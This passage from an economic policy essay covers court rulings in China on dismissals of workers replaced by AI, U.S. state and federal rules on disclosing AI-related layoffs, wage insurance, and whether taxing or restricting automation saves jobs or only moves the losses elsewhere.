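In November 2022, a man surnamed Zhou joined a financial technology company in Hangzhou, China, as a quality assurance supervisor. He checked language models' answers and filtered out illegal content for 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. Language models later took over the checking, and in early 2025 the company offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan a month. Zhou refused the 40% pay cut, and the company ended his contract and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case*.

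An arbitration panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and supported Zhou's claim for more money. The company went to court, lost and appealed. In a case published on April 28, 2026, the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ruled for Zhou again and ordered the company to pay him more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000), according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. This sum may be in addition to the company's original offer.

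The company had relied on a rule that lets Chinese employers end a contract after a "major change in the objective circumstances" on which it was based. The change must make the contract impossible to perform, and the two sides must have failed to agree on new terms. The court said the rule usually covers events such as a merger or a relocation. According to the court's statement, reported in Swezey (2026), *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds*, the company was not shrinking or in difficulty. The judge found that the company had dismissed Zhou because AI was cheaper. The court also held that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable alternative.

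The ruling followed a similar one from Beijing, which the city's labor bureau published on December 26, 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the Beijing case. The worker had collected map data by hand since 2009. In 2024 his employer switched to automated collection, abolished his department and dismissed him. Arbitrators and two courts decided that adopting AI was the company's own business decision, and that a company should foresee that new technology may change its jobs. The company therefore had to bear the risk and pay him double the normal severance.

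These decisions depend on whether automation is a choice, and the courts define choice broadly. The Beijing courts treated adapting to the market as an ordinary business decision, so an employer who automated because its rivals had done so would probably lose too. The employer would have to pay even though an economist might say it had no discretion, because it was better able than the worker to foresee the change.

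The rulings make dismissal more expensive but don't forbid automation. If AI did Zhou's work for 5,000 yuan a month, saving the company 20,000 a month, the company would recover 260,000 yuan in 13 months. Taylor Wessing notes that employers can also end a contract by mutual agreement, or make redundancies because of "major technological innovation" under a separate article of the law. That article sets out a procedure for cutting at least 20 people or a tenth of the staff. A company may therefore have a clearer legal route to dismissing 20 people because of AI than to dismissing one. It can also leave vacancies unfilled, which doesn't require ending anyone's contract.

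Weak enforcement may be another limit. In Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026), Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labor at Cornell University, doubts that the state has the capacity or interest to enforce its labor laws rigorously. Payouts can also be small. A graphic designer in Guangzhou whose work AI had taken over received 41,000 yuan in severance, and winning in court brought him only another 35,000 yuan ($5,200).

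Firing costs can increase or reduce automation. They discourage a firm from replacing someone it already employs, but they also make it riskier to hire a person when a machine could do the work. In *Robots and Labor Regulation* (2022), Traverso, Vatiero and Zaccaria compared industries in 19 Western countries from 2006 to 2016 and found lower robot adoption where dismissal rules were stricter. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), Autor, Kerr and Kugler found that factories in American states used more capital per worker and became less productive after the states' courts began to allow claims for wrongful dismissal.

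Neither result is firm. Countries with strict dismissal rules differ from others in many ways, and Autor, Kerr and Kugler also found strong employment growth, which they could not explain. More capital per worker also does not necessarily mean automation.

Severance reduces automation in the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. In the seven-firm example, a $20 payment for each automated task would cut automation from 65% of tasks to 46%. But the model treats every automated task as a layoff. A firm that shrinks through attrition avoids the payment, so in practice severance would probably encourage hiring freezes as well as slow automation.

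### Asking employers about AI

Disclosure rules leave the decision to the employer but require information about it. WARN laws require American employers to give advance notice of large layoffs. In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its WARN form for employers to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers who check it must name the technology. In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none attributed a layoff to AI or automation, according to the National Law Review.

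Employers cite AI much more freely elsewhere. Nationwide, they attributed 142,393 announced job cuts to it from January through November 2026, 21% of the total, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas figures in Giella (2026), *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. The two figures cover different employers and places, but it would be surprising if none of the New York layoffs were related to automation.

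Employers may be underreporting AI's role in layoffs to the state or exaggerating it to everyone else. In a survey of hiring managers by the website Resume.org, 59% said they emphasize AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders." *SB 951* (2026), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites this result in analyzing a bill that asks for more detail than New York does.

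California's governor signed that bill on September 30, 2026. It applies to workplaces with at least 75 people that close, relocate or lay off 50 or more people within 30 days. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, the employer's notice must state how many jobs are affected, what work the technology will take over and what type of system it is, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

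The hypothetical office that dismisses 40 of its 100 clerks would not have to report the dismissals under this law, because 40 is below the threshold. The office that stops hiring would not have to report either. An earlier draft required employers to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. It also gave displaced workers at larger employers the first chance to bid for other jobs there. The final law omits both provisions and calls for a report on AI and hiring by January 2028.

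The governor also signed SB 947, which bars employers from relying solely on software to decide whom to discipline or dismiss. The law does not limit automation, so a manager may still dismiss someone because software now does their job.

Connecticut has required layoff notices to address AI since October 2026. New York's legislature has passed a broader bill that covers hiring. It would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs lost to AI, including posts they chose not to refill. On August 27 its supporters were still urging the governor to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

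The United States has no federal rule yet. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Under the bill, companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI. Congress had not passed it by early December 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

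Even an honest employer would find some of these questions hard to answer. In the earlier example of 40 customer-service layoffs, the managers could reasonably report nine jobs if they counted only those the chatbot had already replaced, or 20 if they included those they expected it to replace. Getting comparable answers from employers would require a rule on how to treat expected improvements in AI, and probably some audits. An employer that fears bad publicity may also prefer to shrink by not replacing workers who leave, which most of these rules would miss.

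### Help after the job has gone

Retraining, unemployment benefits and wage insurance take effect after the employer has decided which workers to automate. Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. A US program for workers displaced by foreign trade offered it to people aged 50 and over, paying half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

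*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people on either side of the program's age limit. Those eligible returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The paper estimates that the program paid for itself, because people who worked more paid more tax and needed fewer benefits. These results might not hold if AI reduced demand for a worker's skills everywhere at once, because there would be fewer jobs to return to.

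This kind of help can slightly encourage automation, as the retraining row of the table shows, and managers may find it easier to dismiss people who will be looked after. Governments can offset this by charging the employer, as American states already do to some extent by raising an employer's unemployment insurance tax after layoffs.

Programs for displaced workers also miss people who were never hired. A graduate who would have been hired as a clerk if not for a hiring freeze has lost no job and has no previous wage to insure. Much of the evidence on AI so far points to reduced hiring, so young people's eligibility for help would have to depend on being unable to find work rather than on having lost a job.

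### Does steering save jobs or only move the loss?

Supporters of steering automation think much of the automation firms choose adds little to the economy. They can cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that lost rents cancelled most of the productivity gain from American automation. If that is right, the United States could have kept many of those jobs with little loss of productivity. Supporters can also point out that works councils did not visibly reduce productivity in the German factories.

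Skeptics reply that a firm will lose customers if its rivals automate and it doesn't. They can cite the job losses at rivals of French firms that automated, and the warning by Aghion and colleagues that discouraging automation could send jobs abroad. If they are right, a tax on automation or a strict dismissal law would stop an employer from replacing workers with machines, but the workers would still lose their jobs to automated production in other countries.

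The two sides disagree partly about who the competitors are. Firms under the same government might each be glad to automate less if the others did too, and only a law can bind them all, so competition between them is a reason to have a rule. But competition from firms that the government can't regulate makes the same rule more expensive.

The seven-firm example can show how much this matters. Suppose the $30 tax covers only some of the firms and the government returns the revenue to them in equal shares. Taxed firms automate 35% of their tasks and the others 65%. The gains below are per $100 of the firm's original wage bill, compared with a world in which nobody automates:

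| Firms that pay the tax | Gain in profit at a taxed firm | Gain in profit at an untaxed firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $1.63 |
| 2 of 7 | −$1.38 | $4.63 |
| 4 of 7 | $1.63 | $7.63 |
| All 7 | $6.13 | – |

When the tax covers four firms, they do exactly as well as they would without it. When it covers fewer, the taxed firms do worse, and the untaxed firms always gain the most. In practice, the taxed firms would do worse than the model predicts, because it does not include the possibility that a firm with lower costs cuts its price and takes their customers.

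Steering is therefore most likely to work where the rule covers nearly all competitors. A car factory has many foreign rivals, while a hospital's billing office or a city's bus company has few, although a company abroad might take over some of the billing. For work like Zhou's, which a company can do anywhere with an internet connection, a rule in one city or country may protect people who already have contracts without much affecting where the company adds its next job.

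The first side also has stronger evidence about who bears the loss than about how many jobs a policy can save. The productivity estimate is based on the assumption that machines cut costs by 30%, and giving up AI that saves much more than that would cost the economy a lot. The German factories with councils did not end up with more jobs than those without.

A policy that only delays job losses can still help some workers. If a dismissal rule leads an employer to freeze hiring for five years instead of laying off 40 people, a 60-year-old clerk can reach retirement in the same job, and a 30-year-old colleague has more time to look for other work while still being paid. The employer pays for this delay, and the people it would have hired miss out on jobs.
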